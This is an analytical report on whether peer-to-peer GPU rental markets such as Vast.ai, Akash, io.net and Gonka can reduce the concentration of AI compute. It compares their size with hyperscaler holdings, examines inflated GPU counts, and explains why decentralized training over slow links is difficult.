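# Whether peer-to-peer GPU markets can counter the concentration of AI compute

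## What peer-to-peer GPU markets are and the case made for them

A peer-to-peer GPU market is an online platform where many independent owners, called hosts, rent out their graphics processors (GPUs). The platform matches hosts with customers, meters the use and settles the payment. Hosts range from people with one gaming PC to firms with a hall full of servers. Many of the customers want the chips for artificial intelligence (AI). Supporters claim that by pooling hardware from around the world, these markets can also reduce the control that a few very large companies have over the computing power, or "compute", used for AI.

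### What the chips do

Manufacturers first built GPUs to draw video-game images, which requires doing the same simple arithmetic on many pixels at once. AI models need much the same kind of computation. A language model is a huge collection of numbers called parameters, and to produce each word a computer does multiplications and additions with billions of them. Each such operation is a FLOP. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, and the size of a training run in total FLOP. Because chips differ so much, analysts often count them in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of one H100, a data-centre GPU made by Nvidia.

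Training a model means adjusting its parameters repeatedly until its outputs improve. Usually, each GPU processes its own share of the examples, then all the GPUs exchange and average their results before the next step. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of where the two industries meet, explains that one slow machine therefore holds up the rest. This is why developers train large models on a cluster, which is a group of GPUs in one place connected by a very fast network. The biggest models can take tens of thousands of GPUs. Low-communication training is an attempt to avoid needing a cluster. Distant machines each take many steps alone and share their results only occasionally, so far less data has to travel between them.

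Inference, which is running the finished model to get outputs, puts much less load on the network. Allen and colleagues note that 16 H100s are enough to serve DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. Separate requests are also independent, so hosts in Poland and Peru can serve two customers without exchanging data. But a host can only run a model whose parameters it has. In practice, that limits hosts to open-weight models, which anyone can download, and excludes the closed models behind ChatGPT and Claude.

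### From listing to payment

On Vast.ai, one such marketplace, a host installs Linux, the GPU drivers and the platform's software, then publishes an offer. According to *Concepts*, the glossary in Vast.ai's documentation, the offer shows the model and number of GPUs, the memory, bandwidth, location and price, and the longest rental the host will accept. It also includes a speed benchmark and a reliability score, which starts at 60% for a new machine and rises as the machine stays online. A renter who accepts the offer enters a contract with the host and gets an isolated software environment on the host's machine, with sole use of the chosen GPUs.

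Renters can pay a fixed "on-demand" price and keep the GPUs until the contract ends, or pay less by bidding for an "interruptible" rental, in which the job may pause whenever someone else bids more. Vast.ai bills by the second while the job runs, and charges for storage as long as the environment exists. It takes a commission and passes the rest to the host. *For Neoclouds*, a Vast.ai page aimed at data-centre firms, puts the host's share at 75%.

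Akash Network reverses the auction, so that providers bid for the customer's order. The customer sets a maximum price, and providers have about five minutes to bid at or below it, according to *Deployments & Lifecycle*, part of Akash Network's documentation. Accepting a bid creates a lease at that price. The customer pays from a deposit made beforehand in a dollar-pegged credit, according to Akash Network's *Core Concepts*. A blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly, records the orders and bids.

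On Gonka, a third network, customers pay for a model's answers instead of renting a machine. According to Gonka's home page, a developer sends a request for one of three open-weight models to an independent broker, who handles the billing and forwards the request. A host's GPU computes the answer, and other hosts re-run a random share of the results to catch cheating.

### Four things that go by one name

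People call all of this "decentralized compute", along with some things that are quite different.

Vast.ai is the plain case of an open marketplace: independent hosts, their own machines, their own prices, and no special currency.

A token network is a peer-to-peer market that pays or rewards hosts partly in its own cryptocurrency. Allen and colleagues class Akash and io.net among networks that reward people for supplying physical infrastructure through blockchain payments. Another token network, Gonka, mints a set number of GNK coins each epoch, roughly a day, and divides them among hosts in proportion to the computing power each shows in a short test. Gonka's *Designing a Compute-Native Decentralized Economy* (2025) gives the starting figure as 323,000 coins, halving about every four years, with customers' fees on top. A host's income therefore depends on the coin's price. At the end of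 November 2026, Gonka was telling users not to trade GNK until further notice while it investigated an incident on its link to the Ethereum blockchain. Gonka also welcomes "individual hardware owners", but each node needs at least 320 GB of GPU memory, equivalent to four H100s, which rules out ordinary gaming PCs.

Brokers own no GPUs and sell access to other firms' data centres. Two kinds of company do own large numbers of GPUs, hyperscalers and neoclouds. Hyperscalers are the largest cloud and data-centre owners: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and, in many counts, Oracle. Some analysts leave out Meta, which built its data centres for its own use. Neoclouds are newer companies, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, that specialise in renting out GPUs for AI from data centres they own or lease. Uptime Institute's *Neoclouds* (2025) describes them as competing mainly on price, whereas hyperscalers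 sell a wide range of services. Patel and Nishball's *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* (2024) treats brokers, platforms and aggregators as a separate category from both.

Prime Intellect advertises a marketplace for anything from a single H100 to clusters of more than 512 GPUs. Much of what it offers belongs to cloud companies, including Nebius, which published the customer story *Prime Intellect*. Hyperbolic says it pools GPUs from data centres, mining farms and personal machines, which would make it partly an open marketplace. But Nanos, Nishball and Patel, in their hands-on review *Hyperbolic*, class it as an aggregator and refer to an "underlying datacenter provider".

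Volunteer computing is the oldest of the four. Projects such as SETI@home and Folding@home used millions of home computers for science and paid their owners nothing. This made the projects simpler in one respect, because an unpaid volunteer has no motive to cheat, as *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) points out. *A Perspective on Decentralizing AI* (Singh, Lu and colleagues) finds that these projects lack the sophisticated checks and incentives a paid network would need. Volunteer computing is evidence that strangers' machines can be combined to do useful work, but it isn't a market.

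The boundary is less clear when a small data centre lists its spare racks on a marketplace. *For Neoclouds* features a certified European firm with about 50 of Nvidia's newer H200 chips, and invites similar companies to rent out their GPUs between their own jobs. Vast.ai gives certified firms a blue label and a better place in the search results. *Become a Certified Data Center* requires at least five GPU servers and a registered business.

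That firm is a "peer" by the definition above, because it owns the GPUs, sets its own price and can withdraw the offer, just as a gamer can. (If it gave the same racks to a broker to sell under the broker's terms, it would be a supplier to a reseller.) Counting such firms as peers means that the same GPU can appear in counts of both neocloud and marketplace capacity, and that "peer-to-peer" no longer implies that ordinary people own the hardware. Vast.ai says that fewer than 10% of its hosts have the certification, but those hosts may supply a larger share of its GPUs, since a certified host normally brings at least five servers and a hobbyist may bring one card. Renters can't easily tell who owns the hardware, because the platform shows a host's country but not its name, as Nanos, Nishball and Patel found in *Vast.ai*. Akash defines a provider as a data centre. Even Microsoft would be a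 host if it listed a spare rack, and that listing would not make ownership of the world's chips any less concentrated.

### The argument in six premises

The case for these markets as a democratizing force comes in many versions, most of them loosely put. Written out, it goes roughly like this:

1. A few companies hold most of the world's AI compute.
2. A lot of other compute sits idle.
3. A market can gather that idle compute.
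4. The gathered compute is usable for AI.
5. It is cheap enough to reach people who are now shut out.
6. Their access weakens the power of the large holders.

Premises 2 to 5 are about access, and premises 1 and 6 are about power. Someone could accept the argument about access and still reject the conclusion about power, because a student in Nairobi can get a cheap GPU without Microsoft becoming any weaker. "Usable" and "cheap" also need definitions. What counts as usable depends on the job, since summarising a pile of documents and training a large model have little in common. "Cheap" should refer to the effective cost of a finished job, which includes slow machines, interruptions, repeated work and staff time that the advertised hourly price leaves out.

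### Who makes the argument, and what they stand to gain

*We watched social media concentrate. The same thing is happening in AI* (Liberman and Liberman, 2026), an essay in *Fortune*, is mostly about power. David and Daniil Liberman, brothers who were once directors of product at Snap, recall watching Instagram overtake Snap with a copy of Snap's own feature. They argue that this happened because Meta controlled the layer underneath, the audience and the feed, and that compute is now the equivalent layer for AI. In their view, a startup without cloud contracts cannot train a model, and a country without chips cannot compete. They also complain that AI providers retire popular models and cut off access without warning. They propose a network that anyone can contribute to, modeled on Bitcoin. The essay spends much less time on whether scattered machines can do the work, or at what cost.

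The Libermans disclose that they co-created Gonka. Its economic plan reserves 200 million of its 1 billion coins for the founding team, so they presumably profit if the coin rises in value.

Other Gonka material covers some of the premises they skip. Matveeva (2026), in *A Decentralized Network for High Efficiency AI Compute*, a pitch by another co-creator with the same sort of stake, invites owners to join "when your hardware sits idle" and promises much lower prices as the network grows. The economic plan identifies a different source of hardware, cryptocurrency mining, and compares the computing power of GPU mining clusters to that of the top AI companies. Those machines are already in use, and the claim is that AI work would be a better use of them.

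Vast.ai titles its page for prospective hosts *Turn Idle GPUs Into Revenue*, which is its version of premise 2. It has a financial interest in this claim because it earns a commission.

The most careful defence of premises 2 and 3 comes from Lin and Zhang. Their idle compute is a designer's workstation, a gamer's PC, a lab's training cards, a small company's server. What keeps it out of the market, they argue, is trust. A paid stranger can run a smaller model than the customer ordered and pocket the difference, and checking an answer costs about as much as computing it again. Their solution is to hold back each host's pay for a while and check a few jobs at random, choosing which ones only after the host has delivered. Cheating on a job doesn't pay as long as

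p × d × (B + E) ≥ g

where p is the chance of an audit, d the chance that an audit catches a cheat, B any deposit, E the pay still held back, and g the gain from cheating.

A host that does 2,000 jobs a day and waits seven days for its money stands to lose 14,000 payments if it is caught cheating. If honest work is profitable, cheating on one job can't gain more than the payment for that job. So if audits catch 90% of cheats, checking about one job in 12,600 is enough to remove the incentive to cheat. Doubling that rate for safety means about one audit every three days. A busier host doesn't need more frequent audits, because its withheld pay grows with its volume.

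Audits also accuse honest hosts by mistake, a problem Lin and Zhang discuss at length. If hosts will tolerate losing 1% of their income to false accusations, the false-alarm rate has to stay below 0.9%. Two different GPUs can give slightly different answers to the same prompt without anybody cheating, and how low the rate can go across mixed hardware is still an open question.

Lin and Zhang also show that running an otherwise idle card costs money. At the prices of BeeNet, a small live network they use as an example, a host earns 5.6 cents per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). A card answering one request at a time uses about 7.8 cents of electricity to produce that many. If it handles enough requests at once to produce tokens four times as fast, the electricity falls to 1.9 cents. So an owner makes money only if the market can send the card enough requests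 at once. Lin works for an AI company in Beijing and Zhang is at Tsinghua University. They base their description of BeeNet on its public pages and a few dozen test requests.

The case also appears in academic work. Singh and colleagues, at the MIT Media Lab, want to "democratize access to compute" through networks that include phones and laptops. *Scaling AI Workloads with Decentralized GPU Networks*, a talk at the leading machine-learning conference NeurIPS, addressed premise 4 by presenting scattered GPUs as a viable alternative to the cloud for training as well as inference.

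### Replacing the large clouds, or making them optional

Advocates argue for two different conclusions, and some shift between them. The stronger is that peer-to-peer networks will displace the large clouds as the main providers of AI compute. David Liberman told BeInCrypto, a cryptocurrency news site, that he could accept a future in which five giants, including Google and OpenAI, each held a tenth of the market and Gonka's community held the remaining half. He cites Bitcoin as a precedent, saying its network has 26 gigawatts of data centres, more than Google, Amazon and Microsoft combined.

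The *Fortune* essay makes a much weaker claim. It argues that the network "does not need to beat hyperscalers on their own terms", because it "makes the hyperscalers optional" and so limits what any one company can extract. Lin and Zhang also take this weaker position, at least for now. They write that an open network need not take on the large data centres "from day one". They would start with small models that fit on one consumer card, for jobs that can wait a few seconds and don't involve confidential data.

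The strong claim requires every premise to hold fully. The markets would have to gather compute on the scale of the giants, and that compute would have to handle all the same work, including training runs for frontier developers, the companies that make the most capable models of their time. The weak claim requires only a believable alternative. A cloud company that expects its customers to leave over a price rise has a reason not to raise the price, even if nobody ever leaves. A fairly small market could create this pressure, but a tiny one couldn't, because it would fill up after the first few customers. The pressure also exists only for jobs the alternative can do, so a startup that needs 10,000 GPUs in one building gains no bargaining power from a market that can only offer cheap document summaries.

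## How concentrated AI compute is, and how much the marketplaces hold

Whether a peer-to-peer market can put pressure on its competitors depends on its size relative to theirs. Comparing them is complicated because several companies are usually involved with the same chip. For example, Nvidia designs and sells it, Microsoft buys it and rents it out, and OpenAI uses it to run ChatGPT. Making, owning, renting out and using chips are all concentrated, but in different companies and to different degrees. A rental market can affect some of these activities far more than others.

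### Makers, owners and landlords

Very few companies make AI chips. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures the industry's growth, covers five in its ownership data: Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon. Peer-to-peer markets don't change this, because hosts buy their cards from the same makers as everyone else. Akash Network's *GPU Rental Pricing* lists November 2026 prices for only Nvidia cards, from the GTX 1050, an old budget gaming card that rents for two cents an hour, to the company's newest data-centre chips.

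The best data on the concentration of AI compute is about who owns it. Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers, including Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had about a quarter of the total and Meta about a tenth, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

Nobody keeps a public register of who owns which chips, so Epoch AI estimates ownership from sales in *AI Chip Owners*. It starts mainly from the chipmakers' revenue, estimates how many chips of each type that revenue represents, and assigns the chips to buyers using company filings, analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases. It then converts the chip counts to H100-equivalents. Because many of the inputs are uncertain, Epoch runs the calculation many times with different plausible values and reports the middle result.

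Epoch's figures have some limitations. They put a significant minority of chips in a category called "Other", and their total for China excludes chips smuggled into the country. When a data centre has several owners, Epoch informally assigns it to the company that seems to control it. H100-equivalents are based on a chip's theoretical peak speed, which real jobs rarely reach. The most important limitation for peer-to-peer markets is that Epoch counts only AI chips in data centres, so the total excludes the gaming cards in people's homes that advocates hope to use.

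There is less data on who rents chips out. Epoch considers Amazon, Microsoft and Google "almost certainly the top three AI clouds" but gives no shares. Coinage's *Why Akash Network Is Building An Airbnb For The Cloud* put those three companies at two-thirds of the whole cloud computing market, but that figure is older and is a poor guide to GPUs specifically. The companies that rent out chips are not exactly the same as those that own them. Meta has a huge stock of chips but no cloud division, while Oracle mostly rents its chips to others. Microsoft also rents GPUs from neoclouds and rents them out to its own customers.

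New companies can grow large alongside the hyperscalers by renting out GPUs, provided they can raise enormous amounts of money. The neocloud CoreWeave had 1.5 gigawatts of active power in mid-2026, according to Futurum Group's *CoreWeave Q2 FY 2026*. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 corresponded to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, so CoreWeave would have roughly 1.3 million if its mix of chips were similar.

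### Who uses the compute

Use is less concentrated than ownership, at least for now. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably used under half of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the hardware they use. Google and Meta own plenty, but their labs get only part of it, since about half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business and Meta needs a lot of its own to choose the posts and ads people see on Instagram.

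Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates OpenAI's compute at 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind's at 1.58 million, Anthropic's at 1.19 million, Meta Superintelligence Labs' at 1.0 million and SpaceXAI's (formerly xAI) at 0.62 million. Epoch's 90% intervals for the top two overlap, running from 1.25 to 2.19 million for OpenAI and from 1.0 to 2.5 million for DeepMind, so DeepMind may well have been ahead.

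These central estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Whether that is under half of the chips running depends on how long new chips take to start working. Chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million by the end of 2025, but some were not yet fully installed. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running and the five labs used 38% of them. If it takes six months, 12 million were running and the labs used 51%. CoreWeave said in 2025 that it had cut its installation time from about three months to a few weeks, which favours the lower share. However, chipmakers often book a sale before the cloud company receives the hardware, which adds to the delay between sale and use.

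Developers rarely disclose which chips they have, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) estimates their compute from electrical power and spending, with "some guesswork involved". The data so far cover only American labs. Including Chinese labs would change the ranking little, since Epoch believes these five had the most compute of any developers, but it would raise the total for frontier developers.

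Epoch suggests that much of the AI compute the five labs don't use already goes to smaller language-model companies, to running open-weight models, and to other kinds of AI, including image generators, biology models and the recommendation systems behind social media feeds. A startup looking for GPUs is competing with all of these users.

The labs' share is also growing. OpenAI's data-centre power roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025, and since newer chips do more per watt, its computing power about quadrupled each year. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. Epoch works through what would happen if OpenAI and Anthropic started with a combined 20% and continued to quadruple while the world tripled. Their share after t years would be

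20% × (4/3)^t

which doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five.

Epoch calls this projection a "naïve illustration", and its assumptions would be hard to sustain. Once two companies use most of the world's compute, their compute can't keep growing faster than the world's total. For it to keep quadrupling every year, total spending on AI chips and data centres, which was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, would have to more than double annually. But the projection's early years don't run into that limit, and the deals of 2026 also suggest increasing concentration. Anthropic, for example, agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of one xAI data centre and part of another.

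### What a rental market can change

A peer-to-peer market directly affects who rents chips out, because each host that joins gives customers another seller to choose from. It can also affect who uses chips, by letting in people who couldn't get a contract with a large cloud or couldn't afford one. But the GPUs aren't reserved for these people, and a large developer that finds the machines useful can outbid everyone else for them.

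The effect on ownership is weaker and slower. Rental income might persuade small owners to buy more cards, and a market might bring in gaming cards that nobody was using for AI, which would reduce the hyperscalers' share a little. So although the 71% figure is good evidence that ownership is concentrated, these markets are badly placed to change that.

### Registered, verified, available and rented

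The large GPU counts that marketplaces publish don't all measure the same thing. A GPU is registered when somebody has signed it up, verified when the platform has checked that it exists and works, available when a customer can order it today, and rented when someone is paying for it. On some networks, registered GPUs have outnumbered rented ones many times over.

The worst case was io.net, a token network, in 2024. Its explorer, a public page showing network activity, had recently displayed more than half a million nodes. Critics, including the convicted former drug executive Martin Shkreli, questioned the numbers. Protos' *Solana project CEO says ‘sybil attackers’ gamed metric hoping for airdrop* summarises the explanation that io.net's founder, Ahmad Shadid, then published. He said people had faked GPUs to claim a larger share of the tokens the company was about to give its hosts. This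 is a Sybil attack, in which one person poses as many. Some attackers used virtual GPUs sold for the purpose, and others used leaked user IDs to make nonexistent machines appear on the explorer.

When io.net tested the nodes, 120,000 passed, but that number turned out to be fake too. Shadid eventually put the number of GPUs that were real, active and able to work in a cluster at around 12,000, or about 2% of the original count. The month before, investors had put $30 million into the company at a $1 billion valuation.

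More recent figures for io.net are less well sourced. Own Your Mind, a website that scores projects on how much freedom they give users, reports 327,000 registered GPUs, of which about 6,720 (again about 2%) are verified as active on a given day. It also cites reported revenue of more than $20 million a year. If the count of active GPUs is right, io.net now has fewer working GPUs than Shadid found after the attack.

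Token networks are especially prone to fake GPU listings because they may pay hosts for being on the network as well as for doing work. A host on an ordinary marketplace gains nothing from listing a card that doesn't exist, since no customer will pay for it.

### Akash, a small network with a large subsidy

Akash has never had a comparable scandal over its numbers, but they still need interpreting. In Akash's *2025 Year in Review*, Javed reported "1,000+ GPUs deployed across the network" and a utilisation rate of 60%. The first figure is probably cumulative, since Overclock Labs, the company behind Akash, separately said its incentive programmes had brought in over 1,100 high-end GPUs to date.

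Akash had far fewer GPUs in early 2026. The crypto research firm Messari found that an average of 334 were available in the first quarter and 84 were in use, according to TokenPost's *Akash Activates Burn-Mint Model to Link Compute Demand With AKT Value*. Both numbers had fallen by more than half since the previous quarter, when capacity must have been nearly 790. (TokenPost gives the utilisation rate as 33.7%, although 84 out of 334 is 25%.) *Akash Network AKT* (2026), an investment note, records that Akash's live data showed 249 GPUs at 61 providers on 23 June, with 119 of the GPUs active. AMBCrypto (2026), a cryptocurrency news site, found 217 available at around the same time.

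Much of the drop probably came from the end of a subsidy. Akash's community fund, held in the network's AKT tokens, had been paying providers to bring in good hardware. Akash Network's *Provider Incentive Pilot 3* lists 808 GPUs under this arrangement, including 456 H100s, at a total committed cost of about $10.3 million. By comparison, Akash's customers had spent about $5 million on computing in the network's whole history by March 2026 (Javed, 2026, *Q1 2026 Report*). The fund recovered some of the subsidy because it receives what the subsidised GPUs earn.

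Then the contracts began to run out. Akash Network's *PIP3.5*, a funding proposal that token holders later approved, warned that without more money "in demand GPU capacity will leave the network". It budgeted for 120 GPUs, mostly H200s, at a fixed hourly rate for a year. The fund was already supporting 32 newer cards. If all 152 were online in June, they made up about 60% of the network.

Akash's experience counts against the idea that a market can gather idle compute. It had the marketplace, the software and willing customers, and its subsidised H100s were in use 59% of the time between December 2024 and November 2025. Yet Overclock Labs expected providers to withdraw their best machines once the guaranteed payments stopped, evidently because data centres with H100s had better offers elsewhere.

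Akash Network does seem to have real customers. According to its *PIP Spot and Reservation Revenue Share Proposal* (2026), daily revenue rose from $2,297 in February 2026 to $4,950 in May, and utilisation of the subsidised GPUs rose from 59% to 72%. A few hundred GPUs can also serve many people if the jobs are small. Javed reports that AkashML, the network's service for running open-weight models, was processing 1.7 billion tokens a day on OpenRouter, a site that passes developers' requests to competing providers.

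A GPU listed on a marketplace can still be impossible to rent. In *Akash Network*, Nanos, Nishball and Patel report that they couldn't rent even one H200 or H100. When they then requested several gaming cards, they got only a screen saying it was waiting for bids. By November 2026, Akash was at least more open about this, showing "Request access" instead of a price for its newest data-centre chips.

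Akash's founder, Greg Osuri, once planned to draw on 11,000 professional data centres and 7 million smaller sites, according to Lim's *Akash Network Founder Unveils Plan to Scale GPU Supply*. People with a GPU at home had no easy way to join Akash until early 2026, when it began testing Homenode for a few high-end cards.

### Vast.ai, the largest of the three

Vast.ai has nearly 20,000 GPUs in 5,000 machines belonging to more than 1,000 hosts, according to *Vast.ai Named Among Fastest Growing Vendors by Ramp and Brex* (2026), a company announcement from March. The company has an interest in looking big, but it has no token to give away, so fake hardware is less of a problem.

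The average host therefore has nearly five machines and almost 20 GPUs. Either a few very large hosts raise the average, or many hosts are sizeable businesses. Either way, people with a single gaming PC can't account for much of the supply, even if they make up most of the hosts.

The announcement doesn't say how many of the 20,000 GPUs were rented, but Vast.ai's revenue, which had just passed $1 million a month, allows a rough estimate. If that counts only the company's 25% commission, customers were paying about $4 million a month. At the $2.73 an hour that Akash lists for an H100, that would rent about 2,000 H100s around the clock, while renting 20,000 would cost $40 million a month. So most of Vast.ai's GPUs must be much cheaper cards, or idle much of the time, or both.

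| Market | Largest count in circulation | Better-supported count | In use | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vast.ai | nearly 20,000 listed (March 2026) | same | – | over $1 million a month |
| io.net | over 500,000 (2024) | about 12,000 (2024); later about 6,720 active daily | – | over $20 million a year, as reported by Own Your Mind |
| Akash | "1,000+" deployed (2025) | 334 on average in early 2026; 249 in June | 84, then 119 | $253,250 in the first quarter of 2026 |

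*AI Compute Demand Is Outpacing Supply, And Crypto Networks Are Stepping In*, an article in a cryptocurrency outlet, puts the combined revenue of token networks at about $200 million a year in early 2026. That is much higher than the revenues of Akash and io.net would suggest, since these two networks, among the best known, account for little more than a tenth of it. Even if the estimate is right, it equals 0.4% of the $50 billion that OpenAI alone expected to spend on compute in 2026.

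### The markets' share of the world total

If all 20,000 GPUs on Vast.ai were H100s, they would be 0.1% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. The real share is almost certainly lower. The revenue figures suggest that many of the GPUs are gaming cards, which count for much less than one H100 each, although the newest data-centre chips count for more.

The share stays small under other assumptions. It would be 0.17% if measured against the 12 million H100-equivalents in Epoch's lowest estimate of what was actually running. Adding io.net's 12,000 GPUs and Akash's 334, again as if each were an H100, brings the total to about 32,000, or 0.16% of all compute sold. Even if all marketplaces together held ten times as much as these three, their share would be only 1.6%. By comparison, the xAI data centre that Anthropic rents has about 300,000 H100-equivalents.

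The three peer-to-peer markets have too little compute for either version of the advocates' case. For one network to hold half of the market, as David Liberman imagines, it would have needed about 10 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 500 times Vast.ai's entire fleet. The weaker version needs far less, but if the customers using 1% of the hyperscalers' compute (about 140,000 H100-equivalents) moved to these markets, they would need more than four times what the three have combined.

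The hyperscalers' 71% share is 14.2 million H100-equivalents. To reduce that share to its early 2024 level of 63%, the markets would have to add about 2.5 million H100-equivalents of hardware that Epoch doesn't currently count, such as gaming cards. That is 125 times what Vast.ai has, even if all its cards were H100s.

Growth isn't closing the gap either. Vast.ai's supply rose by 48% in the year to March 2026, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled during 2025, by Epoch's count. The two figures aren't quite comparable, since Vast.ai counts cards and Epoch counts computing power. If the mix of cards on Vast.ai stayed the same, its share of the world total halved. To keep pace, its average card would have had to about double in speed over the year.

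### Why idle GPUs are not spare GPUs

Advocates can reply that today's marketplaces have reached only a small part of the available compute. A June 2026 opinion piece in TechRadar, *Why 95% of enterprise GPUs sit idle* (Sherman, 2026), contrasted these GPUs with the AI startups that couldn't get any. If the headline were literally true, there would be an enormous reserve of GPUs that a market could make available.

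The number almost certainly comes from Cast AI's *Kubernetes Optimization Report* (2026), which found that GPUs ran at 5% of capacity on average. Kubernetes is software that runs programs across a group of machines, called a cluster, and Cast AI sells tools that make clusters cheaper to run. The company measured the GPUs of organisations using Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, before those organisations turned on its automation. The sample was large, at 23,000 clusters (Knowles, 2026, *Cast AI report finds 5% GPU use in Kubernetes clusters*), though a cluster can be quite small.

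These are direct measurements, so they are better than a survey. But organisations that connect their systems to a cost-cutting tool may well waste more than others, and they aren't typical of the companies that use most of the world's AI compute. TechRadar's *'5% utilization is a math fail'* also overstated the scale of the data by referring to "millions of GPUs". The "millions" in Cast AI's description of its data include processors, memory, storage and network resources as well as GPUs.

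Reading 5% utilisation as 95% of GPUs doing nothing is the bigger mistake. If a company has 100 GPUs answering customers' questions, and each works for three seconds in every minute, utilisation is 5% but no GPU is free for a full minute. Utilisation is also 5% at a company with five GPUs working constantly and 95 unused for weeks, but only the second company has GPUs to rent out.

Cast AI's explanation suggests that much of the waste is closer to the first case. Companies typically give each AI model its own GPU and buy enough capacity for the busiest moment, but requests arrive in bursts with long gaps in between, and use swings widely during the day and between weekdays and weekends. An outside user could fill the gaps only with a job that can start and stop almost instantly and fits in the GPU's memory alongside the model already there. Some jobs might fit, but the owner would be risking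 its own service for a small payment.

Some GPUs sit idle because their users are hoarding them. Cast AI's co-founder, Laurent Gil, writes that delivery times are long and that giving up capacity "you might not get back" feels riskier than paying too much for it. Scarcity gives companies more reason to keep the GPUs they have. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that in the spring of 2026 there was a run on GPUs at both the hyperscalers and the neoclouds, and that the rental price of an H100 rose by 40%. In August CoreWeave's chief executive described its capacity as "sold out", with $104 billion of orders still to fill (Gerut, 2026, *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites 'sold out' capacity*).

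Every GPU in Cast AI's sample is in a hyperscaler's cloud, and the organisation that leaves it idle is only renting it. Better software can recover some of the waste. On one cluster, letting several programs share each GPU cut the number needed from about 100 to between 25 and 75. But when a customer gives up a GPU, it goes back to Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which can rent it to someone else. Cutting this waste would ease the shortage but leave the same three companies in control of the GPUs.

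Cast AI's figure doesn't apply to the gaming PCs, laboratory workstations and small companies' servers that Lin and Zhang have in mind. Owners can list these machines whenever they like. It is hard to know how many would, but Vast.ai's recent growth is a partial test. In the year to March 2026, its monthly paying customers rose from under 1,000 to over 14,000 and its revenue grew thirteenfold, while the number of GPUs on offer rose by only 48%. Hosts may still be catching up with demand, and heavier use of the GPUs already listed could have met some of it. But if many owners had been waiting only for customers, supply should have grown much faster.

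## Whether scattered GPUs can do the work of one large cluster

If all the GPUs on Vast.ai were in one building with a fast network, they would make a respectable AI data centre. Their being scattered hardly matters for a job made of thousands of separate tasks. But to train one large model, the machines have to keep exchanging results, and over slow connections they would spend nearly all their time waiting. The total number of GPUs on a market is therefore a misleading measure of what it can do.

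### How machines train one model together

The usual way of dividing the work is called data-parallel training. Every machine has a full copy of the model, and each step goes like this:

1. Each machine runs its share of the examples through its copy and measures the errors.
2. It calculates a gradient, a list with one number for every parameter, showing how to change that parameter to reduce the errors.
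3. The machines exchange their gradients and average them.
4. Each machine applies the averaged change, so all the copies stay identical, and moves on to the next examples.

The bottleneck is the exchange, because a gradient has as many numbers as the model has parameters. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long it would take over home internet connections, which typically upload at about 60 megabits per second (Mbps). The example is DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters. If each number in the gradient takes 32 bits, and each machine has to send and receive the full list, one exchange takes

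2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 716,000 seconds

or a little over eight days. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. At 63 million tokens per step, that is about 235,000 steps, so the exchanges alone would take 5,300 years. (Epoch rounds this to 5,000.) Recruiting more volunteers wouldn't shorten an exchange, since each machine would still have a full gradient to send.

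A data centre can handle the same traffic. Imbue, an AI company, described a cluster of 4,088 H100s in which every GPU had its own 400 gigabit-per-second (Gbps) connection. Each connection is more than 6,000 times as fast as the home upload and could complete the eight-day exchange in under two minutes. Epoch estimates that, without special methods, machines on home connections could synchronise in ten minutes only if the model had no more than about 600 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

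### Ways to send less data

One remedy is to exchange results less often. In DiLoCo, a method that Douillard and colleagues published in 2023, each machine takes many steps alone before it communicates. Suppose all the machines start a round with the same parameters, θ, and machine m ends it with θₘ. The machines then calculate

Δ = the average of (θ − θₘ) over all machines

and use Δ as if it were a gradient, to take one big step from θ. This big step includes momentum, meaning that it carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds. According to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a paper by a Google team, momentum produces much better models than simply averaging the copies.

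Epoch reports that DiLoCo works with up to 500 local steps per exchange, with only a small loss in quality. In the DeepSeek example, exchanging once every 500 steps would cut communication time from 5,300 years to about 11 years.

The machines can also compress what they send. Rounding each number from 32 bits to 4 would reduce the 11 years to 16 months. Also sending only the largest quarter of the changes would reduce it to about four months, ignoring the extra data needed to show which changes they are. To limit the resulting error, each machine keeps a record of what it left out and adds it to later updates. A machine can also keep training while it sends one part of the model, so it spends less time waiting.

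These savings reduce the quality of the model. When machines train alone on different examples, their copies of the model diverge, and averaging them improves the model less than using a gradient calculated from one shared copy. Epoch cites results showing that going from one node to eight lowers quality as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. (A node here is one participant, which may have many GPUs.) If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 nodes would need about six times as much compute as a cluster to make an equally good model. That extrapolation goes far beyond what researchers have tested, and many of the compression methods haven't been tested together either.

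None of this helps a machine that is too small to hold the model. At 16 bits per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 takes up 1.3 terabytes, not counting the extra memory needed for training, and the best gaming cards have about 32 gigabytes. The answer is to split the model so that each node runs a few layers and passes the intermediate results to the next node. As layers get wider, the computation in each grows with the square of the width, but the data passed between them grows only in proportion to the width, so slow connections hold back large models relatively less. Pluralis Research, a startup, has compressed the intermediate results up to 100-fold and trained a model with 7.5 billion parameters on a volunteer network. However, nodes that work in sequence depend on each other much more. If the only node holding a certain layer disconnects, the others have to wait for a replacement.

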